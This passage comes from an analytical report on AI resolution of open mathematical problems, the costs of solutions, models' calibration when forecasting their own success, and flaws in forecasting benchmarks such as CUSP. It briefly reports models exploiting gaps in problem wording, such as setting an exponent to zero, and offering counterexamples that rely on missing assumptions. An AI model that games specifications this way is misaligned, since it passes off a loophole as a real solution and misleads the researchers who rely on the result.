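FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch list, uses purpose-built programs instead of Lean to check answers. Each problem asks for a concrete object or an algorithm. The programs can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists, so a problem can't be solved if what it asks for doesn't exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that this is very likely true of at least 10% of the problems and probably of less than 40%. The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. If 10% to 40% of them can't be solved, a system that solved 15 would have solved 30% of the list but 33% to 50% of the solvable problems.

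Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. extrasmall0, in *Moderately Interesting*, gives the numbers for an early version with 15 problems, after GPT-5.4 Pro had produced the list's first AI solution:

| Tier | Who would take notice of a solution | Problems | Solved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | People working on closely related questions | 4 | 1 |
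| Solid result | Specialists in the subfield | 5 | 0 |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad area such as number theory | 3 | 0 |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians | 3 | 0 |

A single solution in the lowest tier is weak evidence that AI could solve only the easy problems. The tiers rate notability rather than difficulty, and a problem picked at random from the 15 would be in the lowest tier 27% of the time.

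The list has also changed in ways that affect any success rate calculated from it. The solved problem was a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had tried and failed to solve it several times and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard speciality journal. Epoch AI removed the problem in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. In March it had removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution, because it judged that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may have been right, but if problems tend to look less notable once AI has solved them and are then removed, the success rate on the remaining problems will understate what AI can do.

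Epoch has also changed how it assigns credit. In August it marked a problem as solved by humans because nobody could cleanly separate the human ideas from the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and suggested counting these as AI solutions if an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer.

Epoch AI describes the list as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The list fixes which problems count, but Epoch doesn't report a percentage score for each model, because it runs models four times on each problem and retires the solved ones. Since June 2026, its website has not shown failed attempts.

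*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), by Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes running a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. They settled the status of 13, or 1.9%. This isn't a success rate for solving open problems, because for eight of the 13 the system found an existing solution in the literature. Only five of the solutions, or 0.7% of the 700, were apparently new.

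An AI checker discarded most of the answers from the 700 attempts before the human grading, so any correct answers it discarded count as failures. Human experts graded 200 of the rest. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and another 50 correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

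Tsoukalas and colleagues encountered similar ambiguity with Lean. Their agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, and only four were unambiguously resolved. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement correctly expresses the original problem.

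### OpenAI's 372 results

In September 2026, OpenAI said a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked mathematicians how labs should release such results and received over 600 replies. According to the group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the survey concerned a case where OpenAI had announced many results without giving details.

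The next release did come with a denominator. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results and said that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported. The success rate depends on which results count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the shares that OpenAI described as full solutions and that had complete Lean proofs:

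| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The figure in the last row should rise, because OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. The other figures could fall slightly, since OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by October 10. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later list may have been harder or less carefully chosen, so the drop from 45% to 9% doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

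A count of problems doesn't show how many times the model tried each one. Testing how well a forecaster ranks problems would also require the names of the 3,600 or so on which the model produced nothing worth publishing.

OpenAI also addressed human help, saying that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, and the most prominent result, a partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure.

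The release also suggests that more important problems are not necessarily harder. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked most important in mathematics. Even if the model attempted all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, about twice its rate on the whole list.

### What a solution costs

Published prices usually cover only the attempts that worked. For OEIS Open, Adamczewski reports an average of $10 for each conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved. The model failed on 345 others, and failed attempts typically ran until the $50 was gone. Including them gives

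$$\frac{147\times\$10+345\times\$50}{147}\approx\$127$$

per solution, or nearly 13 times the reported price.

The same correction applies to the October results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting them makes the cost per result nearly 11 times higher.

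| Attempts | Resolved | Cost of a successful attempt | Cost per resolved problem, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | $10 on average | about $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 2 of 68 | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $47 to $1,384 | over $44,000 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 372 of about 4,000, some only in part | $100 to $1,000 | $1,100 to $11,000 |

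The last row includes partial results and excludes the cost of writing proofs in Lean, which can be the larger expense. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on December 2, 2026, Binder estimates that AI labs spent an average of about $110 to find a solution and about $940 to formalise one. The estimates come from different sets of problems, nine for solving and 49 for formalising, and Binder calls them highly uncertain. If they are even roughly right, a $300 limit for both steps is tight, and the 3% on Bloom's list may reflect the budget as much as the mathematics. Some problems cost far more, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which Binder puts at $2.7 million.

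Binder also avoids relying on the labs' choice of problems. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year, close to the rates from the Wikipedia lists. Between May and early December 2026, 95 of the 300 were resolved, nearly all of them by AI or by people working with it. The share was 50% for the top ten, 20% for the next twenty and about a third for the rest, so how often papers mentioned a problem did little to predict whether it would be resolved.

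The best available base rate for whether anyone will resolve a much-discussed problem is therefore about a third in six months. That rate is a poor guide for the graph theorist, because it includes the labs' attempts with unreleased models and budgets that nobody else has.

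## When a model predicts which conjectures it can resolve itself

Someone choosing a problem for a model rarely knows how often it succeeds in their field, so they may ask the model what it can solve. In August 2026 Khaitan and colleagues, a group at Princeton and Rutgers, tested this approach in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films and vibrating drums. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They wanted half to be little known and half to be fairly well known but not famous.

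On August 12 the model gave each conjecture a probability of success. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, using web search, numerical software and parallel copies of itself that reviewed its arguments.

Only 87 of the 100 problems belong in the count. Eight already had answers on August 12. Other mathematicians had published solutions to six, and the model had solved two itself while drawing up the list. It solved one of those two with a counterexample, a nine-dimensional cube whose weighted surface area exceeds the conjectured limit for convex shapes. Khaitan and colleagues dropped five more problems because their statements were faulty. Three had no clear true-or-false reading, and in the other two the model had exploited a gap in the wording. In one of these, it set an equation's adjustable exponent to zero, which makes the equation hold for every function but doesn't resolve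 the cases the problem was meant to address.

Of the remaining 87, the model resolved nine, people resolved three, and 75 stayed open. Each of the nine has a Lean proof, although several proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Counting every answer on the original list would give 13 out of 100 instead of 9 out of 87, but both rates are far below the forecasts, which averaged more than 60%.

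### Forecasts and outcomes

The 87 forecasts averaged 61.7%, so a calibrated model would have resolved about 54 of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved 10.3% of them. With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 18.5%, but the forecasts were too high in every band:

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
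| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Weighting each band's gap by its size gives the ECE:

$$\frac{42(0.525-0.048)+19(0.621-0.053)+17(0.724-0.176)+8(0.825-0.375)+1(0.900-0)}{87}=0.513$$

All five gaps point the same way, so the ECE equals the difference between the two overall averages, and merging bands wouldn't change it.

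The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would have scored

$$\frac{9}{87}\times\frac{78}{87}=0.093$$

Nobody knew that rate on August 12, so this isn't a fair standard. But a much worse guess would also have beaten the model, since answering 30% to every question scores 0.13.

The model was better at ordering the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.5 for guessing. Nine successes are too few to estimate this figure precisely, and not all of them were independent. One argument settled two linked conjectures, and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the data, keeping related problems together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5.

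### Why the model expected to succeed

The model often treated a plausible reduction as a nearly complete proof, even though the remaining step can contain nearly all the difficulty. Its highest forecast among the 87 was 90%, for a conjecture about the index of a minimal hypersurface. The index is roughly the number of independent ways to deform a soap-film-like surface so that its area shrinks. The model reduced the conjecture to a family of inequalities but couldn't prove them. It gave 85% to a claim that a certain surface in hyperbolic space has index four, but showed only that the answer depends on the signs of two explicit quantities.

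Unfinished attempts by other models look just as promising. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and ran three GPT models on them in turn, passing each model's unresolved attempts to the next. A typical unresolved answer contained between five and eight statements with proofs and gave the impression that a solution was close. Some of this progress was real, since seven of the last model's 11 proofs built on earlier attempts, but answers with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution on the next pass.

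A model can also become more confident without good reason when an answer looks finished. In one software task used by Kaddour and colleagues, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. After reading the browser's existing code, but before seeing any attempt at the change, it estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of an internal option. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking attempt, but that attempt failed. For all three models in the study, forecasts made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished code did, although the differences could have been due to chance.

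Khaitan and colleagues also blame outdated literature. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed five of the six problems that other people had already solved as open, and gave itself a 50% to 65% chance of resolving each. Those five aren't among the 87, so they don't explain the gap between 62% and 10%, but a mathematician who trusted the list could have spent weeks on a solved problem.

The full list of forecasts also shows that the model made far too little allowance for how well known a problem was. For the 92 conjectures that were open on August 12, its forecasts averaged 65% for the little-known half and 58% for the better-known half. It resolved eight of the 46 little-known conjectures (17%) but only one of the 46 better-known ones (2%). For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of settling whether the regular pentagon has the lowest fundamental tone of all pentagonal drums with the same area, and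 it failed.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found a milder form of this on tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. They asked three models to forecast their own success from the task description alone. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. The strongest model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The weakest model's overestimate rose from 38 points to 41.

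### How much of the gap comes from the study's design

Keeping only the high forecasts would make even an unbiased forecaster look overconfident. Suppose 100 conjectures each have a 30% chance of being solved, and a forecaster with random errors says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half. Its average forecast is 30%, which is correct. Keeping only the forecasts of at least 50% removes all the underestimates. The remaining 50 conjectures have an average forecast of 50% but an expected success rate of 30%.

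Leaving out conjectures with low forecasts could in principle explain the whole gap between 61.7% and 10.3%, but only if the forecaster were very strange. If every conjecture had a 10.3% chance of being resolved, a forecaster could be right on average by assigning 61.7% to one in six and 0% to the rest. To produce a list of 87, it would have had to assess about 520 conjectures and assign 0% to about 435 of them. Khaitan and colleagues have no forecasts below 50%, so we can't tell from their data how many conjectures the model assessed or how it rated the ones it left out.

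It is also unclear how much effort the forecasts assumed. The model was supposed to pick problems it could resolve in one or two focused sessions, but the campaign lasted almost three weeks. If the forecasts were for one or two sessions, the model had more time than they assumed and still fell far short, so it was even more overconfident than the scores suggest. But according to an appendix, the original list assumed several weeks of work, in which case comparing the forecasts with the results is about right. The paper doesn't report how the effort was divided among the problems. If the model spent longer on the ones it had rated highly, the AUROC would overstate how well it had judged them in advance.

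The three conjectures that other people resolved count as failures because the forecasts were about what this model could do. If the forecasts had been about whether anyone would resolve the conjectures by September, 12 of the 87 (14%) would have been right, still far below 62%.

The study also covers only one model and one field. Khaitan and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra because they had found it stronger at mathematics than Claude Fable, and they would like someone to repeat the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1.

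### Self-prediction on tasks that nobody filtered

In the closest comparison, *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from 2026 papers in theoretical computer science without seeing the published proofs. Each model stated its confidence while writing, and three runs of GPT-5.5 then voted on whether the proof was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the model in the geometry study, had a similarly low success rate, with 12% to 18% of its proofs accepted, depending on how long it reasoned. Its calibration error was only 4 to 12 points, compared with 51 in geometric analysis. The difference in measures doesn't explain the lower error, because Yang and colleagues used a root-mean-square error, which is never smaller than the ECE on the same bands.

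The filter on high forecasts probably explains some of it, but there were other differences. The theorems were all known to be provable, and the model stated its confidence while already writing a proof, so it could draw on its progress so far. A model can also have a small calibration error without being able to identify its good proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of only about two points, but the checkers accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so it could have achieved that error by giving nearly every proof a confidence close to zero.

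Jenne and colleagues' random sample shows no sign of a 50-point overestimate. An earlier GPT model had scored each conjecture on how viable a near-term solution was. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, with a lot of overlap. The solvers proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and about 105 of these answers passed a check by another copy of the model that wrote them. The scores would look too low if read as probabilities, but they weren't forecasts for a particular solver, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the 105 as solved open problems. Many counterexamples, including one that was a graph with a single vertex, seemed to exploit missing assumptions, as with the two faulty problems in geometric analysis.

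Selection can't explain overconfidence on ordinary hard tasks, though. Kaddour and colleagues chose their 100 software tasks at random, and all three models still overestimated their success before starting, by 35, 37 and 77 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could vary little from task to task.

Newer models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 recent models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, and graded the results on hidden test cases. After each run the model estimated its score. All 14 overestimated, by 21 points on average. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs. In half the runs the model had noted that its work might fail on new cases, but its estimates for those runs were just as far off.

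Those estimates still helped in choosing among a model's eight attempts at the same task, achieving 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. The geometer's judgment is harder because it requires comparing different problems before anyone has worked on them.

*AgentTime* (2026), mainly a study of whether AI agents can predict their own running time, also had models estimate their scores on programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points. But on a task involving the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and an OpenAI model both estimated around 70% when their scores were 7% and 14.5%.

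| Study | Task | When the model estimated | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures, forecasts of 50% or more | Before | 51 points too high |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software changes | Before | 35 to 77 too high |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Before | 13 to 41 too high |
| Cole and colleagues | Engineering | After | 21 too high |
| *AgentTime*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Programming | After | 20 too high |
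| *AgentTime*, Opus 5 | Programming | After | Usually too low, typically by over 10 |

Admitting failure after an attempt is a different skill from forecasting it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*, a Stanford mathematics professor spent about a year asking OpenAI researcher Noam Brown to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model. Each time, the professor reported that the answer was wrong. In 2025 a new model still couldn't solve the problem, but for the first time its response acknowledged that it couldn't. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it involves only one problem and the account comes from an OpenAI employee.

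By 2026, models could readily report failure when the instructions allowed it. In Jenne and colleagues' experiment, the prompt called "unresolved" an acceptable outcome, and the first model returned it for 118 of the 200 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also claimed no solution for 75 conjectures, although it had estimated at least a 50% chance of resolving each one.

### Deciding which problems to attempt

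A geometer who could pay for only 17 attempts would have done better to follow the model's ranking than to choose at random. The 17 problems it rated highest, all at 75% or more, yielded four solutions, while a random 17 would have yielded 17 × 9/87, or about 1.8, on average. The difference could be luck, since a random choice would include four or more of the nine solved problems about 7% of the time. Anyone who wanted as many solutions as possible would also have had to try the other 70 problems, which contained five of the nine.

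Whether a particular problem is worth attempting depends on the probability itself. If a solution is worth *V*, an attempt costs *C*, and the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain is

$$pV-C$$

so the attempt pays only if *p* is greater than *C*/*V*. Suppose an attempt costs $300 and a solution is worth $1,500 to the person paying. The break-even probability is then 20%. For a problem the model rates at 75%, the forecast implies an expected gain of 0.75 × $1,500 − $300 = $825, so the attempt looks like a bargain.

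Now correct the forecast by replacing it with the success rate of its band. The model resolved three of the 17 problems it rated between 70% and 79%, or 17.6%. The expected gain becomes 0.176 × $1,500 − $300, a loss of about $35, and the geometer should look for something else. Some bands have too few successes to use alone, so the table below pools the bottom two and the top two:

| Model's forecast | Corrected forecast | Gain by the model's forecast | Gain after correction |
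|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% (3 of 61) | $525 | −$226 |
| 75% | 18% (3 of 17) | $825 | −$35 |
| 85% | 33% (3 of 9) | $975 | $200 |

At these prices, attempting all 87 problems would have cost $26,100 and produced solutions worth $13,500. Attempting only the nine rated 80% or more would have cost $2,700 and produced solutions worth $4,500. The result for the nine problems is too optimistic because the correction was derived from and tested on the same outcomes.

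The corrected figures are also uncertain. Three successes in 17 are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 41%, so the small loss on the 75% problem could easily be a gain. The case for skipping the 61 lowest-rated problems is much stronger, because their success rate is probably no higher than 13%, below the 20% needed to break even.

Correcting the forecasts matters less when a solution is very valuable. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem. If a solution is worth that much and an attempt costs $300, the attempt breaks even at a 3% chance of success. All three corrected forecasts are above 3%, so the geometer would make the same choice without the correction.

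Replacing each forecast with its corrected value cuts the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.084. Most of this improvement comes from lowering the forecasts overall, since forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture gives a score of 0.093.

Overconfidence also leads models to make poor choices when they decide for themselves which tasks to attempt. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, with a 50% chance that the model could do each one. The models' decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models became more selective after seeing their results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1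 was also shown its failures, but it hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

A correction also has to be fitted to the track record of the model in use. One fitted to Claude Opus 4.8 would lower its score estimates by about 20 points. Opus 5's estimates were already too low, and the same correction would lower them further.

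## Forecasts of whether and when a scientific advance will arrive

A model that misjudges its own chances of solving a problem might still be good at predicting what other people will achieve. To test this, researchers take advances published after a model's knowledge cutoff, ask the model whether and when each will happen, and score the answers. This gives them thousands of outcomes without waiting years. But the people writing the questions already know what happened and usually start from a list of successes, which can make a sensible forecaster look wrong.

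### How CUSP turns papers into questions

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026. The events come from the journals Nature, Science and Cell, from widely shared AI papers, and from AI benchmark leaderboards. Half are in biology or AI, and the rest are in medicine, neuroscience, materials science, physics, environmental science and chemistry. Mathematics has no category, so the results apply to open conjectures only by analogy.

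GPT-4o wrote up to five questions from each paper's abstract, and another model, Grok-3, discarded faulty ones. One of the papers, from December 2025, concerns the mu-opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. It found that drugs favouring the release of a signalling molecule called GTP over its binding could strengthen pain relief in mice without further effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 got all four of the questions with a fixed answer wrong:

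| Type of question | Number in CUSP | Opioid example | GPT-5.4 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, real result | 2,755 | Will such drugs strengthen pain relief without the side effects? | No | Yes |
| Yes or no, altered result | 3,656 | Will a method show the preference for GTP release without strengthening or prolonging pain relief? | Yes | No |
| Multiple choice | 4,128 | Which of four approaches will work? | Drugs that activate the receptor only partially | Drugs that favour GTP release |
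| Date | 2,755 | When will this happen? | November 2029 | December 2025 |
| Open answer | 4,135 | Propose a method | A computational design process | Marked out of 10 |

GPT-4o usually wrote an altered question by raising a number or adding a condition that the paper hadn't met. For example, a one-micrometre film blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and GPT-4o raised the figure to 75 in the altered question.

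### Whether an advance will happen

The six models answered between 45% and 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Always answering no would have scored 57%, because 3,656 of the 6,411 questions were altered ones. Each model's accuracy depended mainly on how often it said no:

| Model | Said yes to real results | Said yes to altered results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 91% | 45% |
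| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% | 52% |
| Always no | 0% | 0% | 57% |

Four of the six said yes slightly more often to the altered results than to the real ones.

Wu and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as giving equal weight to real and altered results. On that measure, always answering no would earn only 50%, and 57% would be the wrong comparison. But their numbers match ordinary accuracy over all the questions. GPT-4o was right on 19.0% of the real results and 76.6% of the altered ones, so its ordinary accuracy is

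$$\frac{2755\times0.190+3656\times0.766}{6411}=0.519$$

which is the published figure. Equal weighting would give 0.478. The comparison with 57% is therefore fair.

The models were also overconfident, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31, but part of this comes from the way the test is built. GPT-5.4 answered no to the real opioid result because the base rate for such a narrow finding was low, which is usually sound reasoning. A forecaster who correctly believed that only one in ten claims this specific comes true by its deadline would answer no to every question with 90% confidence. Because 43% of CUSP's questions have the answer yes, that forecaster would be right only 57% of the time, for an ECE of 0.33, worse than any of the six models.

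*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives some evidence that base rates matter in such forecasts. Half the hypotheses were true, and models that had seen the relevant evidence gave them too low a probability on average but ranked them better than chance. Telling the models to start from 50% made them somewhat better calibrated but worse at ranking. Training them with a score that rewards honest probabilities improved both calibration and ranking. In an unfamiliar field, a trained model still gave probabilities on the right scale but lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses.

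CUSP's yes-or-no questions have another weakness. Grok-3 checked altered questions against the source paper's abstract alone, so a "no" means only that this abstract doesn't support the claim. On a random 500 events, four models scored only 58% to 78% on the yes-or-no questions, even though they could search the whole web, including the papers that contained the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 60%, although it answered 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. One altered question asked whether a study would show that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the supporting oxide in particles smaller than two nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the Science paper behind the question and answered yes, overlooking the size limit. The intended answer is no because the abstract doesn't mention that limit, but the abstract doesn't show that the claim is false for such particles.

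Older models did better on a materials-science test whose answers were checked more carefully. For *Matter-of-Fact*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) had a language model read the full text of 500 papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials, then write matching true and false claims, 8,400 in all and half of them true. A materials scientist who checked 100 claims against the papers agreed with 93% of the labels at first and 99% after discussing the disagreements. The best forecaster, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 20 solved examples in its prompt, judged 72% of the claims correctly. When the same model could read the source papers, it got every claim right in the subset tested, so a careful reader can find the answers there. The test papers date from 2024 to April 2025, and some may have been in the models' training data.

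Matter-of-Fact also shows that a prompt can change how often a model answers yes while barely changing its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini at first got 89% of the true claims right but only 40% of the false ones. Adding 20 solved examples changed these figures to 58% and 75%, but overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%. Claims about numbers were harder than qualitative ones, with best scores of 65% and 78%. This difficulty with numbers may help explain the low scores on CUSP, where the altered result often differs from the real one by a few percent.

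Other studies avoid altered claims. *SFBench* (2026) has materials scientists write 197 claims and rate their feasibility. These ratings don't depend on a small change to a published number, but a model can match them and still be wrong if the experts are wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) describes experiments from papers published after March 2025 and asks for the results. The models were badly calibrated, while human experts were well calibrated. CUSP's altered questions are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of poor calibration about science.

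### Choosing a method is easier than predicting success

GPT-5.4 correctly identified the successful method in 79% of CUSP's multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.022. The other four models were right 43% to 59% of the time and were much too confident.

These questions leave out the hardest part of the forecast, which is whether the problem can be solved at all. They describe a result that one of four methods will achieve, so the model only has to pick the most plausible method. That might be useful to a chemist who has already committed to a problem.

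Without the four options, GPT-5.4 did much worse. Its proposed methods scored about 5 out of 10 overall, but only 3.3 for how closely they matched what the researchers had done. The methods could still have been good, since there may be several ways to reach a result. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to write the abstract of a future AI paper from its key references and its authors' earlier work. GPT-5's abstracts averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. In a simulated year of research, the generated papers also covered a narrower range of ideas than real researchers' papers did.

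People answered questions about 100 AI-related events more accurately than GPT-4o when both had the same background documents. They got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, against 40%. Their date estimates were also closer. But the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but they could still use what they had learned about AI since 2023, when GPT-4o's knowledge ends. The comparison also doesn't cover other sciences or stronger models.

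### Why the date forecasts look late

All six models predicted that advances would arrive later than they did. The median error ranged from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are systematically too conservative about timing and warn that this could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

But every dated event in CUSP had happened by March 2026. Advances that seemed equally likely beforehand but still hadn't arrived are missing, so even an honest forecaster would look late. Suppose the waiting times for a large group of possible advances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 36 months. The honest median forecast for each is 25 months. If the test includes only advances that arrive within 15 months, their average wait is 7 months:

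$$36\ln 2=25.0,\qquad 36-\frac{15}{e^{15/36}-1}=7.0$$

The forecaster's beliefs are exactly right, but its forecasts seem 18 months too late on average, and too late on every question, because the test includes only the 34% of advances that arrive within 15 months. The other 66% would have balanced the errors.

If the forecaster knew that each advance had arrived within 15 months, its median forecast would drop to 6.7 months and nearly all the lateness would disappear. Wu and colleagues compare the models with a simple rule that always predicts the average publication date of the events after each model's cutoff. On GPT-5.4's events, the rule scores 0.86 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.27, but the rule uses information about the test period that the model lacked.

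Some of the criticism still holds. GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023 and LLaMA 3.3's in December 2023, and both models answered questions about the same period. GPT-4o's average forecast date was February 2028, and LLaMA 3.3's was July 2025. Selection can make both sets of forecasts look late, but it can't explain a 31-month gap between models with nearly the same knowledge cutoff. At least one of them must have been badly wrong about how long advances take.

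Adding advances that haven't arrived to CUSP could show which model forecasts better. If we treat each model's average forecast as the median of an exponential waiting time, GPT-4o's implies that 32% of comparable advances would arrive by March 2026, and LLaMA 3.3's implies 63%. We can't tell from CUSP which figure is more accurate because all of its dated events arrived. LLaMA 3.3's smaller errors also may not reflect better judgment, because its forecasts cluster around mid-2025, near the middle of the test period. Wu and colleagues found similar clusters in other models' forecasts. Including only events that arrived can't produce these clusters.

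The geometry study by Khaitan and colleagues selected forecasts in the opposite direction, keeping only high ones, so the two studies' results can't be combined into an average bias.

### What a fair test would include

A fair test would fix its list of possible advances before anyone knows which will happen. Forecasters would give the chance that each advance arrives within each of several periods, such as 6, 15 and 36 months, and the scoring would include advances that don't arrive. In the example above, the honest forecaster would give each advance a 34% chance of arriving within 15 months. About 34 of every 100 would arrive in that time, so the forecaster would be well calibrated. The same beliefs seemed to be off by 18 months when the forecaster had to give dates and only the advances that arrived were counted.

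Much of the list of open problems already exists for mathematics. Jenne and colleagues collect conjectures from new preprints every week. Their June 21 snapshot held 3,030 that a model had labelled as open, and 1,924 remained after they removed papers outside mathematics and GPT-5.4 checked the labels again. Researchers could make dated forecasts for all 1,924 and later count how many had been resolved. They would also need to check for solutions published before the forecasts, since a model's label can be wrong.

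Another option is to ask for a quantity on a fixed date. Every question then gets an outcome, even if progress is slow, and a forecast can be too high or too low. Wu and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the best AI score without tools was 56.8% in April 2026. The six models' forecasts for October ranged from 59% to 68%.

The example of a benchmark milestone is less informative. In April the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents using computers, was 79.6%. All six models expected the first score of 83% to come after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% that month. This was one of a set of questions about the future, and the milestones reached first are the most likely to have come earlier than forecast. Judging the models fairly would require waiting for the slower milestones too.

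Human forecasts of AI benchmark results by a fixed date have been fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was mostly right for five benchmarks related to AI research. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters generally underestimate how fast AI will progress.

### Newer forecasters and mathematical questions

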